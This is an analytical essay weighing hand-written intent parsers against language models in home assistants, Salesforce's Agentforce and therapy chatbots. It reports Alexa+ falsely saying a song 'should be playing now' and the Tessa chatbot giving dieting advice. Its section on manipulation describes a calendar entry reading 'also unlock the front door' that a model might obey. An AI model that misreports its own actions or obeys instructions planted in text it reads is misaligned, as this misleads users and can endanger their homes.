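| Choose "ASAP" from four answers on the screen | Replied "I'm Alexa, not Shaq" | It probably misheard, and did not limit itself to the four answers |
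| Change the temperature on a thermostat | Reported the temperature but could not change it | Unknown |

The fourth row supports using written rules. When Pogue asked for a plumber, Alexa+ asked when he needed one and displayed four possible replies. He wondered why it didn't listen only for those four, as a VoiceXML form did for telephone callers from 2000. When he ordered Thai food, Alexa+ asked whether to use Grubhub or Uber Eats, and he had to answer "Grubhub" four times before it stopped asking. A form with one empty slot and two allowed values would have needed one answer.

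The music failures are different because a template would also have failed if it had sent the same request to the same misconfigured Spotify account. But a developer would probably have written a message for that failure, perhaps explaining that choosing a song requires a paid account. Alexa+ instead told Pogue that the song "should be playing now", and it took him hours to find the cause. A year earlier, it had also told a reporter from Fortune (2025) that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. When Alexa+ apologizes fluently and then plays the wrong song, it hides its misunderstanding at least as well as DOCTOR's stock remarks did.

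A score of half is low, but it does not measure how well Alexa+ controls a house. Pogue took many of his tasks from Amazon's own list of things to try, including making a podcast and writing a birthday song about cats. The old Alexa could do neither, so a fair comparison would give it no credit for them. He tested only one device, with one set of accounts, and one bad Spotify setting spoiled several tasks. Amazon told him that most customers had a different experience and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs.

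Reviewers who use Alexa mainly to switch things on have a more specific complaint. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), Martin Thalberg writes that the old Alexa's limited understanding had often annoyed him, but that it handled his lights, timers, alarms, shopping list and radio. He turned Alexa+ off after a week, which he could do because Amazon let him return to the old assistant.

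### Google's year of repairs

Google began introducing Gemini for Home in autumn 2025 and let households choose when to switch. The switch applies to the whole account and is permanent. Google (2026) publishes notes on every update. Those notes, along with press reports of the later ones, give an unusually detailed list of problems with simple requests after the switch.

| Request or situation | The fault that Google fixed | Date in 2026 |
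|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the kitchen" | Affected devices other than lights | 2 March |
| "Turn on the lights" | Could leave out a lamp named "Table Glow" | 2 March |
| A phrase that starts the user's own routine | Did not reliably start it | 2 March and 28 April |
| Setting an alarm | Could mix up a.m. and p.m. | 5 May |
| "Stop", with an alarm ringing | Could end the conversation and not the alarm | 14 October |
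| Nobody has spoken to the device | Could say "sorry, I didn't understand" | 29 October |
| Setting a timer | Could confuse it with a sleep timer for music | 29 October |

Developers of any assistant have to settle several of these questions, whatever method it uses. For example, they have to decide whether "turn off the kitchen" includes the fridge. Google decided that it means the lights, and used data from the manufacturer to establish that a "Table Glow" is a lamp. Home Assistant's contributors make similar decisions in their templates. Google Assistant had presumably accumulated years of such decisions, and part of the work of replacing it was making them again.

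"Stop" is harder to interpret than it looks, because its meaning depends on what is happening in the house. The October fix, which Oberoi (2026) describes in *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop*, made the word apply to an active alarm, timer or piece of music. A written rule could do this by first checking whether an alarm is ringing. Google had made the problem worse in April by introducing a new version of Continued Conversation, a feature that keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer. "Stop" could then also mean ending the conversation.

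Not all of the faults involved understanding language. The 29 October updates listed in Schenck's *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (2026) also fixed an error that set the alarm volume to zero.

Google spent as much effort on speed. In its notes, it promised to cut the delay for everyday commands by up to 40 per cent in March, and to save up to a further 1.5 seconds for lights and plugs in April. Some people must have been waiting well over a second for a lamp to respond. Google attributes the April gain to a streamlined way of recognising device commands. It does not explain whether that means written rules, a smaller model or something else, so we can't tell from the notes whether Google has put a matcher in front of Gemini.

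It did simplify in other places. In February it added a menu of ready-made actions for automations, such as announcing the time or playing a chime, so people could pick one instead of wording the instruction themselves. In March it shortened its replies, so that "Alright, I've created an alarm for 9 AM" became "Alarm set for 9 AM", which is close to the set sentences that Home Assistant's contributors write.

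Over the same months, Gemini for Home gained abilities that would be hard to write as templates. A user can ask for a light in "the color of the ocean", or set an alarm for the start of a football match. After Google moved to the newer Gemini 3.1 model in May, a user could ask it in one sentence to add the ingredients of a paella to the shopping list and remove the spices from the pantry list. A template writer could cover the wording of that last request, but someone would also need to supply a recipe and work out which items count as spices.

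Reviewers' opinions lagged behind the repairs. In June 2026, Pero's *Google Home Speaker Review* (2026) praised Google's new $100 speaker but found its assistant "still deflating". On 12 November, Keverenge (2026) described lights and timers as recurring problems in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*. Google then released an update focused on speed, and on 25 November Keverenge reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (2026) that every household now had faster responses to common commands.

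The response was warmer. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) quotes a user who had put off the change and planned a way to get Google Assistant back, then found that Gemini switched the lights quickly. Another, who had switched a year earlier, thought the devices had gone "from unusable to usable". In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush (2026) writes that even old speakers had improved dramatically since a poor start. One cheap smart plug stopped working altogether, and a speaker from another manufacturer stayed on a reduced version of Assistant, which still controlled the house but understood fewer of his other requests.

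These are a few people's impressions, and a household that finds Gemini faster in late 2026 is comparing it with an Assistant that Google had been cutting back for two years. Google removed features from Assistant in 2024 and 2025, and some of the users Steele quotes suspect that it let Assistant decay to make Gemini look better.

Both companies have responded to the complaints by repairing their new systems. Google will retire Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, according to Schenck's *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (2026), leaving households with Google speakers no other assistant to choose. Home Assistant kept its templates and tries them before the language model, and its users control when and how the model is involved.

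At two companies with enormous resources, replacing a fixed list of intents with a language model made simple home commands slower and less dependable for at least a year. By December 2026, Google seemed to have fixed much of this, which suggests that the problem was due more to an unfinished system than to a permanent limitation of language models.

### Agentforce and the return of fixed steps

A company that answers customers can less easily spend a year fixing its chatbot, since a wrong refund costs money. Salesforce's older product, Einstein Bots, combined a trained classifier with scripted conversations, like the other platforms of the 2010s. In October 2024 Salesforce released Agentforce. A business using Agentforce describes in ordinary English the topics its chatbot should handle, gives instructions for each, and lists the actions it may take, such as looking up an order. A language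 model processes the customer's message and selects the topic that applies and the actions to use.

This removed most of the writing that had made the older chatbots expensive. Salesforce put Agentforce on its own help site, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI was handling so many of the conversations. The reduction shows that Salesforce was willing to rely on the system, but it doesn't measure how many customers got the right answer.

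In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that Salesforce's executives trusted language models less than they had a year before. One of them, Sanjna Parulekar, said everyone at the company had been more confident then. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, the chief technology officer for Agentforce, said a model given more than about eight instructions began to omit some of them. In the report's clearest example, Vivint, a home-security company with about 2.5 million customers, had instructed its chatbot to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes the chatbot didn't, for no reason anyone could identify.

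Long lists of instructions cause trouble because small failure rates compound. Suppose a model follows each instruction 98 per cent of the time, a figure invented for illustration, and that its lapses are independent. It then follows all eight instructions in 0.98⁸, or about 85 per cent, of conversations. With twenty instructions, the figure is 67 per cent. Krishnaprasad's remark suggests that the real position is worse, because a longer list also seems to make the model more likely to miss each item.

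The survey should never have been one of those instructions, because ordinary software can detect the end of a conversation every time without understanding what the customer wrote. Vivint and Salesforce solved the problem with a fixed trigger that sends the survey without involving the model.

Salesforce replied that the report oversimplified its position. The company said it was still using language models, but combining them with fixed logic where a business needs the same result every time. It does this with Agent Script, a small programming language it introduced in late 2025. The software executes a script's lines of logic exactly as written, to check conditions, run actions and store values, and sends the lines of prompt text to the language model.

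Take a shop that gives refunds for 30 days after a purchase. Its script might work like this:

1. The logic checks whether the customer has proved who they are. If not, it moves the conversation to the steps for checking identity.
2. It runs the action that looks up the order and stores the date of purchase.
3. It compares that date with today's. For a purchase 12 days old, it adds prompt text telling the model to offer a refund. For one 45 days old, it adds text telling the model to explain the time limit.
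4. It sends the finished prompt to the model, which writes the reply.

The author can also attach a condition to an action, so that the model gets the refund tool only if the customer has passed the identity check and the purchase is recent enough. This matters more than the wording of the prompt, because a customer whose 45-day-old purchase is too old for a refund can't persuade the model to use a tool it doesn't have. Hewitt's home assistant, described in the previous section, checks an action after the model proposes it, whereas Agent Script can withhold the action beforehand.

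The model still has to recognise that "this thing arrived broken and I'm sick of it" is about a refund, and work out which of the customer's orders "this thing" refers to. If it picks the wrong order, the logic will apply the 30-day rule to the wrong purchase. The script's author also has to foresee the conditions and put them in the right order, as with older chatbots, so the work that Agentforce was supposed to remove comes back for the steps where mistakes matter most.

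Salesforce sells Agent Script as a remedy for the limits of language models, so its executives had a commercial reason to talk about those limits. Vivint's surveys are better evidence than the executives' general loss of confidence, because a customer observed the fault and a specific change fixed it. But the example shows only that a rule is the better way to start an action that follows from a known event. It doesn't show whether a rule would have correctly interpreted what Vivint's customers said.

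### Therapy chatbots

Unlike DOCTOR, the scripted therapy chatbots of the 2010s taught exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and question unhelpful thoughts.

Woebot, which the psychologist Alison Darcy launched in 2017, was the best-known scripted therapy chatbot. Its writers worked with clinicians on everything it could say. It interpreted users' messages, at first mostly with written patterns and later with trained classifiers, then selected the next piece of the script. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, gave it to 34 people aged 18 to 28 who reported symptoms of depression or anxiety, and gave 36 others an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, the Woebot group had fewer symptoms of depression than the other group. Anxiety had fallen in both groups and did not differ between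 them.

Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration. She also said that AI was moving faster than the regulator, which had not yet worked out how to assess products built on language models. The closure is therefore not evidence that a generative therapist worked better than the scripted one. Woebot had a script it could defend to a regulator but could not afford the authorisation process, and there was no clear process for the language models that users now expected.

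The case of the Tessa chatbot is closer to a before-and-after comparison. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St Louis and colleagues wrote it to help prevent eating disorders, and X2AI, a company now called Cass, ran it. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), the researchers tested the scripted version on 700 women at high risk. Those who used it worried slightly less about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list, and the difference remained after six months.

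The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered the chatbot Tessa on its website. In May 2023, as the charity was about to close its telephone helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and published its answers. It had recommended cutting calories and weighing herself regularly, which is dangerous advice for people with eating disorders. The charity took Tessa down within days. According to National Public Radio, Cass had added generative features to its system the year before. The head of Cass said the charity's contract covered the change, but the charity said nobody had consulted it. Fitzsimmons-Craft said the advice was not in anything her team had written.

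The scripted Tessa had also made mistakes. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), Chan and colleagues reviewed its conversations and found unsuitable replies. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, the program encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities, evidently because it had treated the message as an answer to an exercise about good points. Any rule can misfire like this, and the result here was ugly. But a reviewer could find the reply in the script and correct it, and a misfire could not produce diet advice because the script contained none. After the change, the people responsible for Tessa's content no longer knew what it could tell a user.

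That leaves open whether a generative chatbot built for therapy from the start can do the job. Researchers at Dartmouth College spent several years on one, Therabot. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz told MIT Technology Review that an early version, trained on therapy transcripts, produced a lot of "hmm-hmms" and "go ons" and blamed the user's problems on their mother. DOCTOR's script gave similar replies in 1966, such as PLEASE GO ON and TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. The team got better results by training the model on conversations they wrote for the purpose.

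Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them the chatbot Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Users spent an average of more than six hours with the chatbot and rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

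The table shows the three trials side by side. Effects are differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations so that results from different questionnaires can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Chatbot | Replies | People | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot, 2017 | Scripted | 70 | Electronic book | 0.44 on depression |
| Tessa, 2022 | Scripted | 700 | Waiting list | About 0.2 on worries about weight and shape |
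| Therabot, 2025 | Generative | 210 | Waiting list | 0.85 to 0.90 on depression, 0.79 to 0.84 on anxiety, 0.63 to 0.82 on eating concerns |

Therabot's effects are by far the largest, but the trials don't show that generating its replies is the reason. Its users had more severe symptoms to begin with than Tessa's, so they had more room to improve, and they used it for four weeks, compared with two for Woebot's users. Therabot was also compared with a waiting list, which tends to make any treatment look good because people on it know they are getting nothing, while Woebot was compared with a book. Therabot's published effects also reflect the work of human supervisors, who read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety, for example when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply from the chatbot.

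Pooling more trials has not settled whether generative chatbots work better than scripted ones. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents*, combined 15 randomised trials and found average effects of 0.64 on depression and 0.70 on general distress, with larger effects for generative chatbots than for those that select stored replies. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots and found an average effect of only about 0.30, barely distinguishable from no effect. Other differences between trials, such as who took part and what the comparison group received, can also produce a gap between scripted and generative chatbots in analyses like these.

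A direct comparison avoids that problem, and Woebot's company ran one before it closed. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone and colleagues (2025) assigned 160 adults to a scripted or a generative version for two weeks. The company had set limits on the generative version's output. The two groups reported similar satisfaction and a similar relationship with the program, and neither had a serious adverse event linked to it. The trial was exploratory and too small to detect the kind of rare harm that ended Tessa, and two weeks is a short time to find out whether either version helps people get better.

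## Does the argument for replacing language models with intent parsers hold?

The trouble with Alexa+ and Gemini for Home came from particular products, and Google has since repaired much of its own. The case for written rules is more general. Its supporters rarely set it out in full, but it comes to six premises:

1. The task has few actions.
2. Written patterns can cover what users say.
3. The same input gives the same result, which makes the system reliable.
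4. A parser that fails reports the failure, while a language model guesses.
5. A parser can do only what people wrote, so it is easier to audit and harder to manipulate.
6. A parser costs less to run.

An intent parser can replace a language model when the task is narrow, with few actions, and the parser recognizes most of what people ask for. It is then worth preferring because its output is repeatable, its failures are visible, and it is easy to audit and cheap to run. Its low cost is little help if it misses a third of requests and nothing else handles them.

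### 1. The task has few actions

An intent parser is enough for a light switch, a kitchen timer or even a bank transfer, which needs only two accounts and an amount. But developers define intents for the actions their system offers, and users also make requests that don't fit those intents, often two at a time.

Alan Nichol, who works on the open-source chatbot platform Rasa, gives this example in Rasa's *It's about time we get rid of intents* (2019): "Yes that place sounds great. What are the opening times?" The message confirms a choice and asks a question, so a program that assigns one intent to each message has to drop one of them. With 20 intents there are 190 possible pairs, and for each pair the developer has to decide whether to answer both parts, and in which order, or to ask the user what they meant. Rasa's software accepted pairs, but only those that appeared in its training examples.

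A template writer can split two commands joined by "and", much as A.L.I.C.E. split off a leading "yes". This works for "turn off the lamp and lock the door" but not for "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", where the split leaves "warmer" with no verb and no device.

Lists of intents also grow. One user on Rasa's forum had more than 2,000 frequently asked questions to cover. Nichol's own assistant, which encouraged people to offset their carbon emissions, had an intent for users asking whether it took a cut of each purchase. Then somebody asked who collected the money. That question was similar but not the same, and Nichol was unsure whether it needed its own intent.

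The premise is most likely to hold where the system's owner also controls the list, as in a household. In a company, other departments will want the chatbot to handle their questions too, so a task that was narrow at launch may not be two years later.

### 2. Written patterns can cover what users say

Nichol also objects to the idea that each message has an intent. In Rasa's *Breaking Free from Intents* (2023), he argues that people say what is on their mind, and that a message may make sense only at a particular point in the conversation. Three examples from the two articles are worth testing against written rules as well as classifiers.

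| Message | What came before it | Could written rules handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| "ABC12345" | The bot asked for an order number | Yes, with a form that has an empty slot for the number |
| "not zelle. a normal transfer" (Zelle is an American payment service) | The customer's earlier message about a payment | Perhaps, if the program keeps the earlier message and has a pattern for corrections |
| "I have a broken leg" | The bot suggested a visit to the bank's branch | Only if somebody had thought of broken legs |

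The order number is a weak example. In 1977, GUS completed fragments like this from its own last question, and Rasa's forms fill the slot even if the classifier mislabels the message. The broken leg is a much stronger example, because no bank would write "leg" into its templates. A developer could treat every unrecognised message at that point as a refusal to come in, but then "is there parking?" would count as a refusal too.

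Rasa tested the broken-leg conversation with six different reasons for not coming to the branch. Its program, in which a language model chose among prewritten replies, got three right without any training conversations and five after a single example. Rasa chose these six cases to sell its own product, so they can't show how often customers write like this. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the program's misses are more out of date than its successes.

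Open Voice OS's developers defend rules for a different kind of request, such as setting a timer or changing the volume. JarbasAl, writing in 2025 about language models in general and not about Rasa, accepts that rules have a reputation for being brittle outside their domain. For these simple commands, though, JarbasAl calls the rigidity a feature, because an almost correct three-hour timer is no use. Writing good rules takes expertise, and JarbasAl proposes sharing the work among an open project's contributors.

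This doesn't answer Nichol's objection. The parsers that JarbasAl praises, for numbers, dates and colours, run only after another component has chosen the intent. They can convert "nine minutes" correctly every time, but if the speaker says "give me a shout when the pasta's had nine minutes", something first has to recognise a request for a timer. JarbasAl's case for precision therefore holds for extracting the values in a request, but recognising the request still needs the flexibility Nichol argues for.

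The two positions are closer than they look. In 2019 Nichol also wanted models to be "deterministic and testable", and rejected sampling replies from a large language model. Intents have also lasted longer than he expected. He predicted that advanced teams would have moved away from them by the end of 2020. That December, *We're a step closer to getting rid of intents* (Nichol, 2020) announced that Rasa had made them optional, so a model could predict the bot's next action directly from the message. In 2023 Nichol still called intents "extremely useful".

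Developers can measure coverage before choosing between an intent parser and a language model by writing templates from one batch of real requests and trying them on 200 new ones. If 170 match, coverage is about 85 per cent, with a margin of error of 5 points. The people in the sample matter more than its size. Household members learn which phrases work and can invent their own, whereas a customer with a billing problem has never seen the templates and won't adapt to them.

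### 3. The same input gives the same result, which makes the system reliable

Language models do give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. The server would repeat its results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users don't control what other people send, so the variation looks random.

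The lab's fix slows the model down, but hosting companies could offer repeatable output if customers were willing to pay for it. A household that runs a small model on its own computer, one request at a time, should see less variation even without the fix. It may still see some, because how the software splits a long request can also change the rounding.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the graphics chips to the list of causes. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the working and the model's accuracy. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before a short tool call for a lamp, and two runs can diverge at any of them.

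An intent parser gives the same result each time, whether right or wrong, and this consistency is more useful to people who use the system often. For example, a household might use 20 phrasings, each once a day. A parser handles 17 of them and always fails on the other three, while a language model gets 97 per cent of requests right and makes its errors at random. In the first week, the parser fails 21 times and the model about four. By the second week, the family has probably stopped using the three phrasings or written templates for them, so the parser no longer fails. The model still makes about four mistakes a week, and nobody can predict which requests it will get wrong. Someone who phones an airline once a year has no chance to learn which phrasings fail, so the model is better for that caller.

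A parser is also easier to test because it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. If it passes a test sentence once, it will pass until somebody changes its rules or lists. If a program's errors are random, it has to pass the same sentence about 300 times in a row before a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on that sentence less than 1 per cent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

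A deterministic matcher guarantees the same output only for identical input. Most users would call it unreliable if it accepted "turn on the desk lamp" and rejected "turn the desk lamp on". A language model is more likely to treat the two sentences alike.

### 4. A parser reports failure, while a language model guesses

A strict parser reports when no rule matches, as the 1967 ELIZA did with "I DIDN'T UNDERSTAND YOU", but it gives no warning when the wrong rule matches. In the French university course, the hand-written patterns answered only about a third of the students' questions. More than a quarter of those answers were wrong, and the students had no way to tell which ones.

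The claim about language models is true of some and false of others. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions in subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. The table combines the benchmark's current figures with those in the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

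| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B, a very small model | Not stated | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

Models that know more do not always guess less. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guessed on most of the questions it missed. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort gets 79 per cent right and has a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, of 67. It therefore gives about 12 wrong answers in every 100, more than half of the 21 it misses. A developer who wants a model that fails openly instead of guessing can select for that, and may not need the most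 capable model.

The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and half of the rest wrongly gives 10 wrong answers. A model that answers only 20 correctly and 10 per cent of the rest wrongly gives 8. The first model's rate is five times the second's, but the two are almost equally likely to mislead a user.

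A benchmark of facts also doesn't measure how often a model will switch on the wrong lamp. In the more relevant test, of out-of-scope requests, a small language model caught many more than the best trained classifier did. A strict template matcher would probably have rejected nearly all of them, along with many requests that it should have accepted. Telling users that a request has failed doesn't solve their problem either. A bank's parser would return an apology to the customer with the broken leg, who would still need a way to open an account from home.

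### 5. A parser can do only what people wrote

Rule-based systems are easier to audit. When a rule goes wrong, a developer can find the line responsible, and JarbasAl points out that in an open project any contributor can do so. With a language model, the developer can see the request and the result but has only weak evidence about why one led to the other. A Salesforce guide for software architects describes the same gap in the company's own earlier product. A company in a regulated industry may have to show that it followed a particular process for a given transaction, and an inspector won't accept "the agent decided" as an explanation.

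A rule-based assistant is harder to manipulate through text it looks up because it keeps that text separate from commands. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's words and anything it looks up as one stream of tokens. If it reads out the day's appointments and one of them contains the words "also unlock the front door", the model may act on them. A rule-based assistant sends the appointment straight to the speech synthesiser, so its matcher never receives the text. However, it will unlock the door for anyone who says the right phrase, including an actor on television, unless the developer has added a check on who is speaking.

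Rules are also easier to read one at a time than in bulk. A contributor can check a single Home Assistant template, but nobody can check the 14 million English sentences that the templates produce together. Salesforce's guide describes two possible faults in the written logic around its language model. Logic placed before the model's step runs once at the start and again after each action, so if the model uses two actions to answer one message, a line that saves a record could save it three times. Logic placed after the model's step never runs if an action's result is set to display directly. Both faults are deterministic, but a person could read the script carefully and miss them.

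Much of the safety claimed in this premise comes from the fixed list of actions. Developers can restrict a language model to the same list, so the parser's own advantage is that people can trace how it interpreted a request.

### 6. A parser costs less to run

An intent parser does cost less per request than a language model. Once the templates exist, matching one more sentence costs almost nothing, even on a small computer. The price of a language model request depends on the model and how much text it reads and writes.

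Suppose a home assistant sends 1,500 tokens with each command, mostly a list of devices and tools, and gets back a 30-token tool call. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, and $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's input price falls to $0.40 per million for *cached* tokens, which OpenAI's servers have recently processed and stored.

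| Set-up | Cost per command | Cost per year at 200 commands a week |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.0033 | $34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, with 500 more tokens of reasoning | $0.0083 | $86 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.0132 | $137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, with 1,400 input tokens cached | $0.0026 | $27 |

A small model that only sorts requests, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, would cost about $2.60. Astra's $137 is probably less than the household spends on electricity, but it is a lot to pay for switching lights.

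Companies often pay for several model calls per request. Salesforce's earlier system made at least three for a simple exchange (to choose the topic, choose the action and write the reply) and five or more for a longer task. Three Sol calls of the size above cost about one cent in total.

This bill leaves out the cost of writing and maintaining the rules. If a company pays a developer $60 an hour and the templates need ten hours of work a month (both figures are invented), the rules cost $600 a month. At one cent per request, the language model would be cheaper for any company with fewer than 60,000 requests a month. Home Assistant's users don't face this trade-off because volunteers write the templates and thousands of homes share them.

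### Limiting the model to a fixed list

A developer who wants the parser's limits but broader coverage can let a language model interpret the request and keep everything else fixed. In Rasa's 2023 design, the model could choose a reply but not write one, so nobody would read a sentence that the company hadn't approved. Rasa therefore told customers that the system "does not hallucinate". But the model could still choose the wrong reply, as it presumably did in the three cases it missed, and an approved answer to a different question can mislead a customer as badly as an invented one.

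Salesforce limits actions by withholding tools, as in the refund script. In its bank transfer example, a variable called `validation_passed` starts as false. Written logic checks the accounts, the amount, the transfer limit and the balance, and the model gets the transfer tool only after that logic has set the variable to true. The accounts and the amount then come from stored values, so the model can't change them at the last moment. Salesforce warns authors never to let the model set the variable, because that would bring back the uncertainty the check was meant to remove.

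If the system hears "fifteen hundred" as "fifty hundred", though, and the customer has $5,000, every check will pass. The remedy is to state the assumption and ask the user to confirm it, as the 1967 ELIZA did when it printed its assumption and asked SHALL I GO ON? Limiting the model to a list of actions also doesn't limit how often it uses each one. Salesforce warns that the model may call a tool repeatedly if the tool remains available after use and the instructions don't tell the model to stop. To prevent this, the author has to add another written rule, a flag that withdraws the tool after the first call.

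With these limits, a language model provides most of the benefits described in the fifth premise and covers more phrasings than a parser. It is still slower, more expensive and harder to explain. That tradeoff is usually worthwhile for a company whose customers all describe their problems differently. Someone who gives a lamp the same command every night waits longer and gains nothing from the wider coverage.

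### Letting the model write the rules

The other compromise uses a language model once, to write rules that then run without it, so each request is nearly free and the same question always gets the same result. In the experiments on bank questions, the rules that Kimi K2 wrote were almost always right when they matched, but they missed more than a third of the questions. A better method of combining rules reached 92 per cent accuracy.

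Some forms of these rules are easier to audit than others. Kimi K2 wrote 126 regular expressions for five intents, and a person could read them all in an afternoon. The more accurate method adds up the weights of every matching rule, so no single rule explains a result. Neither experiment tested the rules on out-of-scope requests.

The model can also help maintain the rules. In a hybrid system, the language model handles the requests that the templates missed. It can draft templates for the most common ones, for a person to approve or reject. Wallace's volunteers did this work by hand for A.L.I.C.E. As models improve, more and more of these templates will save time and money without making the system more accurate.

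This is a sensible way to build a parser, but it weakens the argument for replacing language models, because the parser's coverage now comes from a language model's knowledge of English. The developer still relies on a language model, but uses it while writing the parser instead of while the parser is running.

### ELIZA as a precedent

People who argue for written rules often mention ELIZA, usually meaning DOCTOR. DOCTOR could hold a conversation with about 200 rules in 1966, but that doesn't show that a few hundred could run a house, because it had no task to fail at and relied on users to make sense of its replies. Users can't make up for a failed command in the same way, such as when a lamp stays off. Weizenbaum wrote in 1967 that any continuity readers noticed in his famous printed conversation, apart from the last reply, was an illusion, because the program had answered each message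 without regard to the ones before. He added that users would invent reasons for odd replies until the reasons became too many or contradicted one another, and then change their opinion of the program.

Weizenbaum's arithmetic script is a better precedent. He introduced it as an example in which the system had "not merely to entertain but to perform some useful service". It used about a dozen keys, reported what it couldn't match and asked before acting on an assumption. In the same paper he acknowledged his debt to two earlier programs, Bertram Raphael's SIR and Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT. SIR inferred facts in much the same way as the ball-and-sphere dialogue. STUDENT used something close to an ELIZA script to turn algebra problems into equations, and sometimes asked a question to settle an ambiguity. Ten years later Bobrow and his colleagues described GUS.

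These programs support the premise about few actions and, to some extent, the one about reporting failure. They barely support the one about coverage, since the evidence for each program is a conversation that its own makers printed. Phoenix is a stronger precedent for rules. Its makers tested it in 1993 on strangers' flight requests, and it did slightly better than AT&T's trained system.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

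Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, drew a very different conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes the hand-built one. According to Sutton, the general methods that win are search and learning, because computing keeps getting cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition. In the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

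The history of chatbots mostly fits Sutton's claim. Volunteers wrote 41,000 categories for A.L.I.C.E., and language models with no hand-written replies far outperformed it. Learned systems took longer to catch up in flight booking, where a parser trained without hand-written rules still performed well below Phoenix in 2005. Sutton's claim is about the long run, and a company that had relied on it in 1993 would have waited a long time for the better product.

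The levelling-off may not matter for a narrow product. If a family's templates stop improving once they handle 99 per cent of its commands, no one in the family would notice. The lesson applies more strongly where coverage is the problem, because programs can learn the ways people phrase a request better than experts can list them. Language models are also getting cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20 per cent less than the version before it, and its cached input cost 60 per cent less, so the cost argument for rules gets weaker each time a company with many customers reviews it.

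Sutton's essay is about knowledge that researchers try to write down but a machine could learn instead. Some chatbot rules are knowledge of this kind, such as "people say 'kill the lights'", which a trained model can learn from millions of examples of speech. Others are decisions, such as "refunds end after 30 days" or a bank's transfer limit, and someone has to make them however much computing power is available. In a 2019 article for Rasa, Nichol argued against intents but made an exception for business logic, since a company knows its own rules before the first customer writes in.
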